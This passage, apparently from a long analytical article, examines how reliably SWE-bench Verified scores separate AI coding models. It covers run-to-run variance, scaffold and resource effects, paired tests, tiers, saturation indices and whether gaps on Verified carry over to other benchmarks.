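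All the combinations in the study scored between 16 and 64 percent, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating its spread as a universal constant. Scores near the top of the scale vary less by chance. At 96 percent, the standard error of a single score is 0.88 points, and the standard deviation between runs can't be larger than that if the tasks vary independently. Chance might still explain why Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0 percent at Vals AI and 96.0 percent in Anthropic's own tests.

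### What averaging over several runs reduces

Developers often average scores over several runs. Anthropic used five runs for Claude Opus 5. Keenable's timeline of Claude's results, *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, lists a 25-run average for Claude Opus 4.6.

Averaging several runs reduces the random error from individual runs. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so five runs cut it by more than half and 25 cut it to a fifth. But every run uses the same 500 tasks, so averaging doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. The next table shows the effect of averaging for a system with a mean score of 75 percent, assuming the same standard deviation between runs as Devstral-2's.

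| Runs averaged | Error from luck in the runs (points) | Error from the choice of tasks (points) | Combined error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 1.59 | 1.61 |

The combined error hardly shrinks after the first few runs, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks. We can ignore that part if we only want to know whether B beats A on these 500 tasks, and 25 runs then give a very precise answer. We need the combined error to judge whether B would also beat A on other bug reports.

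Even 1.59 points is probably too low for that second question. The formula assumes the tasks were drawn independently, but nearly half come from Django, and a model that knows Django well will do better on many of them. No standard error accounts for the uncertainty in extending the results to other programming languages or kinds of work.

When both systems have several runs, a paired comparison can still remove most of the error they share. For each task, we subtract A's success rate from B's, then calculate how much these 500 differences vary. Tasks that both systems nearly always resolve add almost nothing to this variation.

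For comparisons on a fixed set of tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each system needs. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the true gap, the number is:

*runs* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *Δ*)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of reaching it. The table shows the results for the smallest, median and largest observed standard deviations.

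| True gap (points) | Runs each if *σ* = 0.7 | If *σ* = 1.5 | If *σ* = 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two or three runs are enough to detect a five-point gap, but a one-point gap may take dozens. Repeated runs quickly become expensive. The study's 60,000 attempts used 25.6 billion tokens, and *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) calls full repeated evaluation of dozens of models "prohibitively costly".

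### Memory and time limits

Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of test conditions that stay the same from run to run. If a computer has too little memory for a task, the model may fail that task 25 times out of 25.

In a SWE-bench experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic gave a model up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but by only 1.54 points in total. The post does not specify whether the problems came from Verified, where a similar effect would amount to about 8 of the 500 tasks. That advantage would rarely be significant by itself, but it could widen a two-point gap past the three-point threshold.

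The effect was much larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which models carry out various tasks through a command line. Anthropic first enforced the recommended memory and processor limits strictly, stopping a task as soon as it exceeded them, and infrastructure errors interrupted 5.8 percent of tasks. Without limits, that share fell to 0.5 percent and the model's score rose by 6 points.

Part of that gain came from approaches that tight limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models started by installing a large set of standard packages, and under tight limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed little memory. Tight limits can therefore change which of two models scores higher, in addition to lowering both scores.

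SWE-bench tasks need less memory than those on Terminal-Bench, which probably explains the smaller effect. Anthropic nevertheless recommends scepticism about any leaderboard gap below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Three points is also the smallest significant gap with 61 discordant tasks, but the paired test accounts only for chance, and differences in hardware add further uncertainty.

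Evaluators also set different time limits on Verified. The timeout study allowed two hours per task, while the developers of the model Step 3.5 Flash allowed four in one of their tests. The measured effects of time limits again come from Terminal-Bench. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that lifting both the time and memory limits raised scores there by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. We expect time limits to matter less on Verified, where most fixes are a few lines long, unless the evaluators' connection to the model is slow.

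Anthropic has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it has not measured this. Averaging runs can help if evaluators spread them over different hours and days.

### Prompts and scaffolds

A small change in the prompt can have only a modest effect on the score. Keenable reports 81.42 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with a modified prompt. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists the same model at 80.8 percent, about three tasks lower.

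Changing the whole scaffold can matter far more. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone changed scores on Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test. OpenAI also reports gains of up to 3 percent on Verified when the scaffold calls the model through its newer interface.

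Some models' scores depend much less on the scaffold. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model of that name scored 74.4 percent in its developers' own scaffold, 74.2 in the public SWE-agent scaffold and 72.0 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The first figure is an average of four runs. The first two scores differ by a single task, and chance could account for much of the gap to the third.

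#### Epoch AI's upgrade

A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. When Brand and Denain reviewed the benchmark in June 2025, Epoch AI's scaffold used tools that some models often failed to call correctly, and those attempts counted as failures. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33 percent with that scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent with another, a difference of more than 120 tasks.

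Epoch AI replaced its testing set-up on 12 February 2026. The new version has one editing tool in Anthropic's format and one in OpenAI's. Many other developers have adopted these formats, so models are more likely to be able to use them. Epoch AI also changed the token limits and the environments where the code runs, then retested its key models. It describes the improvement as significant but does not give its size for each model. Because several things changed at once, the effect of the tools alone can't be worked out from the new scores. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out the older results, which prevents readers from mistaking the upgrade for progress by the models.

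Epoch AI's scores still differed from the developers' own figures. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the upgrade, gives GPT-5.1 a score of 68 percent in Epoch AI's scaffold, while OpenAI reported 76.3 percent. The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, which goes too far because the two organisations may also have used different tasks, limits and model settings.

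#### When the scaffold changes the ranking

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only how the scaffold managed the conversation. One version kept the full record of the work. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Out of 169 tasks from Verified, the model completely solved 43 with the first version and 72 with the second. But it was severely constrained, with only 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per task. The benefit would probably be smaller with more room.

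Data from Bjarnason and colleagues show that a change of scaffold can affect some models' scores much more than others', so the choice of scaffold can alter comparisons even when every model uses the same one. The table gives average scores over ten runs, at the temperature recommended for each model.

| Model | nano-agent (%) | R2E-Gym (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5 | 34.9 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 | 34.4 |
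| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 | 23.9 |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent, but the two are almost level in R2E-Gym. Chance can't explain the change, given ten runs each and standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.5 points. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. R2E-Gym also allowed at most 100 tool calls per attempt, while nano-agent allowed 500.

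The temperature setting also affected some models more than others. Lowering it to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, but barely changed Devstral-2's, which went from 63.5 to 63.8 percent.

The benchmark's maintainers run every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so no model gets better tools than another. This can still favour a model that suits those tools. Letting each developer choose its own scaffold avoids that problem, but the score then measures the model and the scaffold together. Readers can allow for this only if developers describe their set-ups, and Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that they often publish coding scores with very little information about the scaffold, prompts or tools.

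## Which tasks still separate the leading systems

Liu and colleagues counted the tasks that still separate systems on the public leaderboard, using task-by-task results downloaded on 30 July 2026. Their data cover 134 submissions to Verified from 2023 to 2025. The two best submissions each resolve 396 tasks, or 79.2 percent, well below the newest models' scores of about 96 percent. The study therefore describes the plateau near 80 percent, and only some of its findings apply to later models.

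### Effective size

Liu and colleagues define the effective size of a comparison as the number of tasks that some, but not all, of the compared systems resolve. The table gives this number for progressively larger groups of systems from the top of the leaderboard.

| Systems compared | All resolve | None resolve | Effective size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
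| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| All 134 | – | – | 468 |

Nearly every task separates at least two systems in the full pool, but two thirds of the tasks don't separate any of the top ten. The top two systems differ on 36 tasks, and each solves 18 that the other fails, so they tie.

Part of this decline occurs because a smaller group of systems has fewer chances to differ in its results. Comparing groups of equal size avoids this problem. For the ten best systems submitted in 2023, the effective size was 6 percent of the benchmark, because they failed almost every task. It was 50 percent for the ten best of 2024 and 33 percent for the ten best of 2025. Verified separated the leading systems best when they resolved a moderate share of the tasks.

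The effective size must be even smaller for the newest models. The top three at Vals AI failed 15, 18 and 19 tasks, so between 4 and 52 tasks separate them, depending on how much their failures overlap.

### Are the shared failures broken tasks?

Liu and colleagues argue that defects such as unfair tests are not the main reason tasks stop separating the leaders. They cite time estimates that human reviewers made in 2024, before any of the top ten systems existed. Of the 285 tasks that all ten systems resolve, reviewers estimated that 49 percent would take under 15 minutes and none would take over four hours. Of the 51 that none resolve, they estimated that 14 percent would take under 15 minutes and 33 percent would take over an hour. If broken tests caused the failures, Liu and colleagues would not expect the failed tasks to look harder to people.

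The argument works for the uninformative tasks as a whole, because all ten systems resolve 285 of those 336 tasks, and a test that rejects correct fixes can't explain a success. The argument is much weaker for the 51 tasks that all ten systems fail, since reviewers expected an engineer to finish about two thirds of them within an hour.

If flaws are equally common in easy and hard tasks, the time ratings set a rough limit on how many of the 51 tasks are flawed. In the whole benchmark, 39 percent of tasks are labelled "under 15 minutes", so about the same share of flawed tasks should have that label. Only 7 of the 51 have it, which limits the number of flawed tasks to about 18. But flaws are probably more common in longer tasks. For example, the pull request behind sympy-18199 resolved three issues, so the original fix was longer and the tests check behaviour that the task description leaves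 out. Reviewers also estimated how long each task would take on the assumption that it was sound, so a long estimate doesn't rule out an unfair test.

Studies that examined the tests directly suggest a higher number. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks its model often failed, and at that rate about 30 of the 51 would be flawed. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems resolved. The table above lists between 35 and 41 such tasks, so the judges must have flagged about 30 to 35. These should all be among the 51 if both studies used nearly the same leaderboard entries. At Epoch AI's lower rate of 35 percent, 18 would be flawed. Defects may therefore account for a third to two thirds of the shared failures.

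Most of the 51 tasks can be solved. In a later evaluation by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have resolved at least 36 of the 51, although that doesn't prove those tasks are fair.

Liu and colleagues also checked for memorization by testing whether the top ten systems did better on older fixes. The correlation between a fix's year and the share of systems that resolved it was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the models may have seen fixes from every year in training.

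### Nested solutions

Two systems with equal scores could have different strengths, with one good at Django and the other at SymPy. To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues measured nesting, the share of the weaker system's resolved tasks that the stronger system also resolves. A value of 1 means the stronger system resolves every task the weaker one does.

They compared this with the value expected from the scores alone. If the stronger system resolves 77 percent of all tasks and its successes are unrelated to the weaker system's, it should also resolve 77 percent of the tasks the weaker system resolved.

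| Tasks resolved | Systems | Median nesting | Expected from scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 370 or more | 16 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| 300–369 | 38 | 0.913 | 0.708 |
| 200–299 | 48 | 0.828 | 0.530 |
| 100–199 | 23 | 0.712 | 0.370 |

Leading systems mostly resolve the same tasks. The top two together resolve 414, only 18 more than either does alone, and the top ten together resolve 449.

However, nesting above the expected value doesn't prove that the leading systems have become alike. Almost every system solves the easy tasks, so any test that mixes easy and hard tasks will show nesting. The excess is largest among the weakest systems in the table. The part that isn't nested doesn't necessarily reflect different strengths either. By the estimate in the previous section, two runs of Devstral-2, which averages 63.5 percent, disagree on about 60 tasks. That corresponds to a nesting of about 0.91,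 nearly the same as for two different systems in its score range.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates how many separate abilities the same 134 sets of results could reflect. Sha and Zhao looked for independent patterns in the passes and failures across systems and tasks, then calculated an effective number of patterns, giving larger patterns more weight. This number would be 1 if a single pattern explained everything and about 106 if the results were random. For Verified it was 7.9, which Sha and Zhao treat as an upper limit. Correcting for the all-or-nothing scoring roughly halves it.

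The largest pattern in the results is overall ability, which has a correlation of 0.999 with the total score. The second pattern mostly separates systems from before and after the start of 2025. A much smaller pattern reflects differences between projects, such as Django and Sphinx, so systems do specialize somewhat, but this has little effect on the results.

At least part of the apparent convergence among systems came from tasks becoming easy for all of them. The effective number of patterns fell by 28 percent as average scores rose from 25 to 66 percent, but Sha and Zhao found no decline when they repeated the analysis on 70 tasks where the amount of disagreement had stayed about the same.

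### Ranks and tiers

Liu and colleagues applied an exact version of the paired test from the previous section to the top thirty systems, whose scores span 8.8 points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Even for the most clearly separated of these pairs, two equally good systems would show a difference at least that large more than half the time. The test could not separate systems up to five places apart either.

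Systems further apart in the ranking could sometimes be distinguished. The top thirty form 435 possible pairs, and 194 of them (44.6 percent) differed significantly when tested one at a time. But if all thirty systems were equally good, about 22 of the 435 tests would still come out significant by chance. Holm's correction requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, to keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 percent. After the correction, 41 pairs (9.4 percent) still differed significantly. Some of the other 153 differences are probably real too, but these data aren't enough to identify them.

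Liu and colleagues suggest replacing ranks with tiers. The highest-scoring system leads the first tier. Going down the list, each system joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. Without the correction, this gives three tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Tasks resolved | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 382–396 | 76.4–79.2 |
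| 2 | 12 | 362–378 | 72.4–75.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 352–359 | 70.4–71.8 |

With the correction, there are only two tiers, one of 19 systems and one of 11. The boundary between them is partly a matter of convention, since the lowest system in the first tier resolves only four more tasks than the highest in the second. Systems in the same tier aren't necessarily equal.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reached similar results with a different test on the leaderboard of 1 September 2026. None of the 45 pairs in the top ten differed significantly. The top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier, compared with 19.2 points and three tiers two years earlier. The test could detect larger differences, because when Dong and colleagues picked ten leaderboard entries about 5.7 points apart, each fell into its own tier.

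Regrading the top thirty systems with the stronger SWE-ABS tests shrank the leading tier from 23 systems to 5, so weak tests had been hiding some real differences. The stronger tests still could not separate neighbouring systems. They reversed the order of 8 neighbouring pairs, but so did removing a similar share of each system's passes at random, so these changes of rank are mostly noise.

#### Why a larger set separates more pairs

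Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs of systems on the original SWE-bench test set, partly because it has more tasks (2,294) than Verified. If neighbouring systems disagreed on the same share of these tasks as they typically do in Verified's top thirty, the smallest significant gap would be 1.4 points, or 33 tasks, compared with 3.1 points on Verified.

The other reason is that the systems tested on the larger set are further apart. The 24 systems score between 0.2 and 52.6 percent, and the typical gap between neighbours is 42 tasks, compared with one task in Verified's top thirty. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbours near the top would take about 26,000 tasks like the existing ones, far more than the full original collection contains.

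### Where the benchmark measures best

Item response theory, a method for analysing exams, estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. Liu and colleagues used a version in which the probability that a system resolves a task is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes *b*. A task provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) of information about a system, which is largest when the system has an even chance of success and close to zero when it almost always passes or almost always fails.

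The benchmark measures ability most precisely for systems somewhat below the median of the 134. The information from all tasks adds up to 278 units for a median system but 118 for one in the top ten, so the standard error of the ability estimate is about 50 percent larger at the top. The new models that resolve 96 percent of the tasks are probably even further from the point of highest precision.

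The tasks that no longer separate the top ten have a higher average discrimination than those that do, 2.52 against 1.82, because the model measures discrimination over the whole pool of systems. A task that most 2025 systems resolve and most 2023 systems fail gets a high value, even if it can't separate any two of the current leaders. Selecting the tasks with the highest discrimination would therefore keep many that don't help rank the top ten.

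An even simpler model describes the pool well. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Stanford University's AIMS lab fits a model that gives every task the same discrimination, holding out a fifth of the 67,000 results. When a held-out success is paired with a held-out failure, the model gives the success a higher chance of passing in 94 percent of pairs.

#### Internal consistency

Liu and colleagues also calculated KR-20, a measure of how consistently a test's questions agree about who is better:

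*KR-20* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*σ*²)

In this formula, *n* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share of the compared systems that resolve a given task, and *σ*² is the variance of the systems' total scores. KR-20 is near zero when success on one task is unrelated to success on another, because the sum in the formula then roughly equals *σ*². It approaches 1 when the same systems tend to succeed across many tasks, which spreads out their totals.

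Consistency is 0.994 for all 134 systems, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. A common guideline is at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for research on groups. By that standard, Verified is excellent for measuring the whole pool but poor for ranking the top ten. Any test becomes less consistent when the people taking it have similar abilities, so the drop doesn't mean that the tasks have got worse.

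### One model in several scaffolds

Most leaderboard entries combine a model with a scaffold built by the submitting team. Liu and colleagues identified the model and scaffold for as many entries as they could, but only 61 of the 134 entries name a single model in a usable form.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds. That range of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the spread of the top thirty. Claude Sonnet 4 varies by 99 tasks across eight scaffolds, and GPT-4o by 78 across six. For models run in at least two scaffolds, the median range across scaffolds is 15.6 points. For scaffolds run with several models, the median range across models is 12.0 points.

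The best scaffold also depends on the model. Of two scaffolds, EPAM's AI/Run and the open-source Agentless, one scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o, a swing of about 75 tasks. No fixed correction for the scaffold could therefore turn the leaderboard into a ranking of models.

These ranges reflect more than the effect of the scaffold. Teams chose their own models and settings, and some put in much more work than others. Scaffolds also changed over time, so some of the apparent difference between scaffolds may be a difference between early and late versions. For example, EPAM submitted AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and it resolved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

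### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a single number for how far a benchmark has lost its ability to separate the leaders. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with a standard error:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

*SE* = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when *S* is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and low below 0.3. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 scored 0.7 or more. The mathematics benchmark MATH-500 scored 0.92, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, scored 0.22.

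We can calculate a minimum *S* for Verified from Liu and colleagues' data. The fifth system on the leaderboard resolves at least 382 tasks, so it trails the leader by at most 2.8 points. The standard error is 12.4 points, so *R* is at most 0.23 and *S* is at least 0.95.

That standard error is so large because the formula divides by √*n* instead of *n*, which treats 500 tasks as if they were about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep the size of a test from dominating the index. With all 500 tasks counted, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the minimum value of *S* to 0.32. The default version can also miss real differences. If the first model scored 80 percent and the fifth 75, *S* would be 0.85, or high saturation, although a paired test would find a clear difference if the two models had different results on 61 tasks. Dong and colleagues use a paired version of the index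 that keeps the same adjustment for size. Verified scores at least 0.87 on that version if the first and fifth systems disagree on 61 tasks.

A high index doesn't show that scores have stopped rising. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its leaders can't be separated and their scores are near the ceiling. If the leaders can't be separated but their scores aren't near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The index doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent after leading scores near 80 percent had looked like saturation. Verified could still show that a new model was much stronger, even though it could no longer rank the existing leaders. That is hardly possible now, because the leading model fails only 15 tasks. Vals AI's top three models give an *S* of 0.98 when the third model's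 score is used in place of the fifth's.

### Differences among correct solutions

Tasks that every leading system resolves may still reveal something about ability, because the systems can reach a correct fix in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this idea on science, mathematics, cybersecurity and coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench. The researchers selected tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. An AI judge compared transcripts of correct solutions by those models with transcripts of correct solutions by models from the next half-year. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder tasks.

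The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. That baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. In coding, the useful information was mainly in the models' written reasoning. Hiding it more than tripled the error, while hiding the tool calls made almost no difference. This limits the method for the leading commercial models, since their developers often don't release the full reasoning. The judges also had trouble with new kinds of models, and in science and mathematics they underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

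## Whether a gap on Verified predicts a gap elsewhere

People usually compare Verified scores to find out which model will do better at work outside the benchmark. The same models' results on other tests show how often a gap on Verified also appears there, and whether models that tie on Verified also tie there.

### Models tied near 80 percent

By February 2026, developers had reported Verified scores between 79.6 and 80.8 percent for at least five models, with the highest and lowest only six tasks apart. The table compares these five models on other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-rebench collects new GitHub issues every month. SciCode tests programming for scientific research, and APEX-Agents consists of long professional tasks. GDPval-AA rates work on expert tasks using Elo, the rating system used in chess.

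| Model | Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | SWE-rebench (%) | SciCode (%) | APEX-Agents (%) | GDPval-AA (Elo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 52 | 29.8 | 1606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 59 | 33.5 | 1317 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | – | 54.6 | 44 | 6.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 52 | 23.0 | 1462 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 47 | – | 1633 |

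Most of these figures come from Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which lists all its Terminal-Bench results in one scaffold, Terminus-2. MiniMax reported the figures for its open-weight model M2.5, except the SWE-rebench score, and averaged four runs on Verified in Claude Code. Google's and MiniMax's SciCode scores match for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the scores in that column are probably comparable. SWE-rebench (2026) ran every model five times on 57 issues from February, but it ran GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, while Google's figures for that model use a higher setting.

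SWE-rebench is the most similar of these tests to Verified, and the models remained largely tied on it. Four of the five scored within 4.6 points of each other, a difference of less than three issues out of 57.

M2.5 is the exception, 10.7 points behind Opus 4.6. Its tie with Opus 4.6 on Verified held in more than one set-up. MiniMax ran both models in two other scaffolds, and M2.5 led by 0.8 and 0.2 points. The benchmark's maintainers also ran both in a single scaffold, where M2.5 scored 75.8 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 75.6, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Only Vals AI found a clear gap, with M2.5 at 74.2 and Opus 4.6 at 78.2.

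Opus 4.6 also led M2.5 by 12.1 points on SWE-rebench's 48 new issues from January, according to AI-Radar, a technology news site. Over both months, it led by about 12 issues out of 105. M2.5's score on Verified may depend more on familiarity with the benchmark's old public tasks, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

Results from monthly sets this small can also be misleading. Another open-weight model, GLM-5, trailed Opus 4.6 by 9.6 points in January but only 2.5 in February. Between those two measurements, SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per attempt and, for some tasks, started giving models the names of functions that the tests call.

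Verified was much less informative about other kinds of work. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.6 points on Verified and 14.5 on Terminal-Bench. Part of the Terminal-Bench gap came from the scaffold, since GPT-5.2 scored 62.2 percent in OpenAI's own Codex, which would cut the gap to 6.3 points. But Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which covers a corrected version of the test, shows a similar pattern for another pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Sonnet 4.6 by 1.4 points on Vals AI's run of Verified and by 13.5 on Terminal-Bench.

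No model was best at everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench, SciCode and APEX-Agents but came last of four on GDPval-AA, 316 points behind Sonnet 4.6. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Sonnet's work about 86 percent of the time. Someone choosing among these models by their Verified scores would have had no reason to expect these differences.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

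Claude Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6, scored 13.1 points higher on Verified. Scores on other tests in Anthropic's system card also rose. SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design drawings to the issues, and OSWorld tests the use of a desktop computer. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the share of Opus 4.6's failures that disappeared.

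| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Gain (points) | Fall in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 93.9 | 13.1 | 68% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 77.8 | 24.4 | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4 | 82.0 | 16.6 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1 | 59.0 | 31.9 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8 | 87.3 | 9.5 | 43% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0 | 56.8 | 16.8 | 28% |
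| OSWorld | 72.7 | 79.6 | 6.9 | 25% |

A gap near the top of Verified can still be meaningful. Mythos Preview's 13-point rise suggested that it was a much better programmer, and every coding test in the table supported that conclusion.

Differences in set-up are too small to explain gains of this size. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran several models in the same scaffold for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent, 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure, and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 percent, 7.2 points below OpenAI's. GPT-5.4 led by 4.3 points on the developers' figures but trailed by 6.2 in CAIS's scaffold. So a change of scaffold can reverse a five-point gap on Pro, but even the larger of these two shifts would not erase a 24-point gain.

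Verified made Mythos Preview's jump look more unusual than it was. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, compared the model with the trend in the best public scores from all companies. On Verified, the model was ten months ahead of the trend, because scores had hardly moved for most of a year. On SWE-bench Pro, it was about three months ahead, though memorization may have contributed there too.

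The post also estimated that Mythos Preview was one to two months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly more than Mythos Preview. These estimates are uncertain, and they favor Mythos Preview because they count it from its announcement but other models from general release. Still, the gap on Verified correctly predicted the direction of the change, though it predicted the size poorly.

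### Models above 93 percent

By September 2026, nine models had scored between 93.0 and 97.0 percent in Vals AI's tests. The next table shows how they did on harder tests, with two lower-scoring models for comparison. A dash means the sources here give no score.

| Model | Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (%) | Real-SWE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
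| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 84.6 | – | 30.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4 | 54.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 85.8 | 34.4 | 22.4 | 16.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6 | 78.3 | – | Under 10 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4 | 77.5 | 20.8 | Under 10 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4 | 71.5 | – | – | 28.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 80.5 | 33.8 | 21.4 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4 | 80.9 | – | Under 10 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0 | 79.0 | 14.3 | – | – |
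| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 71.9 | 21.1 | 10.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0 | 81.3 | – | – | 31.2 |

Vals AI ran all the models in the first two columns, using one scaffold for each benchmark. The other evaluators ran models in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, usually those made by the model's developer, so their columns compare combinations of model and tool.

The three GPT-5.6 models make the cleanest comparison because they come from one developer and all used Codex on Terminal-Bench 3.0. Sol, Terra and Luna rank in that order on both benchmarks, but only 3.2 points separate Sol from Luna on Verified. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose 74 tasks are harder, the benchmark's maintainers measured the three at 34.4, 20.8 and 14.3 percent, so Sol completed more than twice as many tasks as Luna.

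A gap of five points or more on Verified can disappear on another benchmark. Opus 4.8 trails Terra by 6.8 points on Verified, but the two are level on Terminal-Bench 3.0. It trails Luna by 4.4 points on Verified but leads it by 6.8 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. In the maintainers' results for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Opus 4.8 also finished ahead of Terra, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, which beat it on Verified by 4.8 to 7.0 points. However, Terra, Luna, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 all beat Opus 4.8 in Vals AI's runs of the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the reversal depends on the tasks or the tools.

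Other gaps on Verified did appear on other tests. Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 95.0 percent on Verified, Opus 4.8 at 88.6 and GPT-5.5 at 82.6. The three models rank in the same order on Cognition's FrontierCode, which sets demanding coding tasks to production standards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 29.3 percent for Fable 5 and 13.4 for Opus 4.8. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives the same two figures for the test's Diamond set, and 5.7 for GPT-5.5. The order is also the same on SWE-bench Pro, where R&D World's table lists scores of 80.0, 69.2 and 58.6.

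Opus 5 also beats Opus 4.8 on Senior SWE-Bench, a test from the data company Snorkel. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Opus 5 solved 62.1 percent of the tasks, a relative improvement of 40 percent over Opus 4.8, which implies that Opus 4.8 solved about 44 percent. On tasks that involve investigating and fixing a fault, Opus 5 led Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 8 points, although the three models are within 2.0 points of each other on Verified.

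#### Private company code

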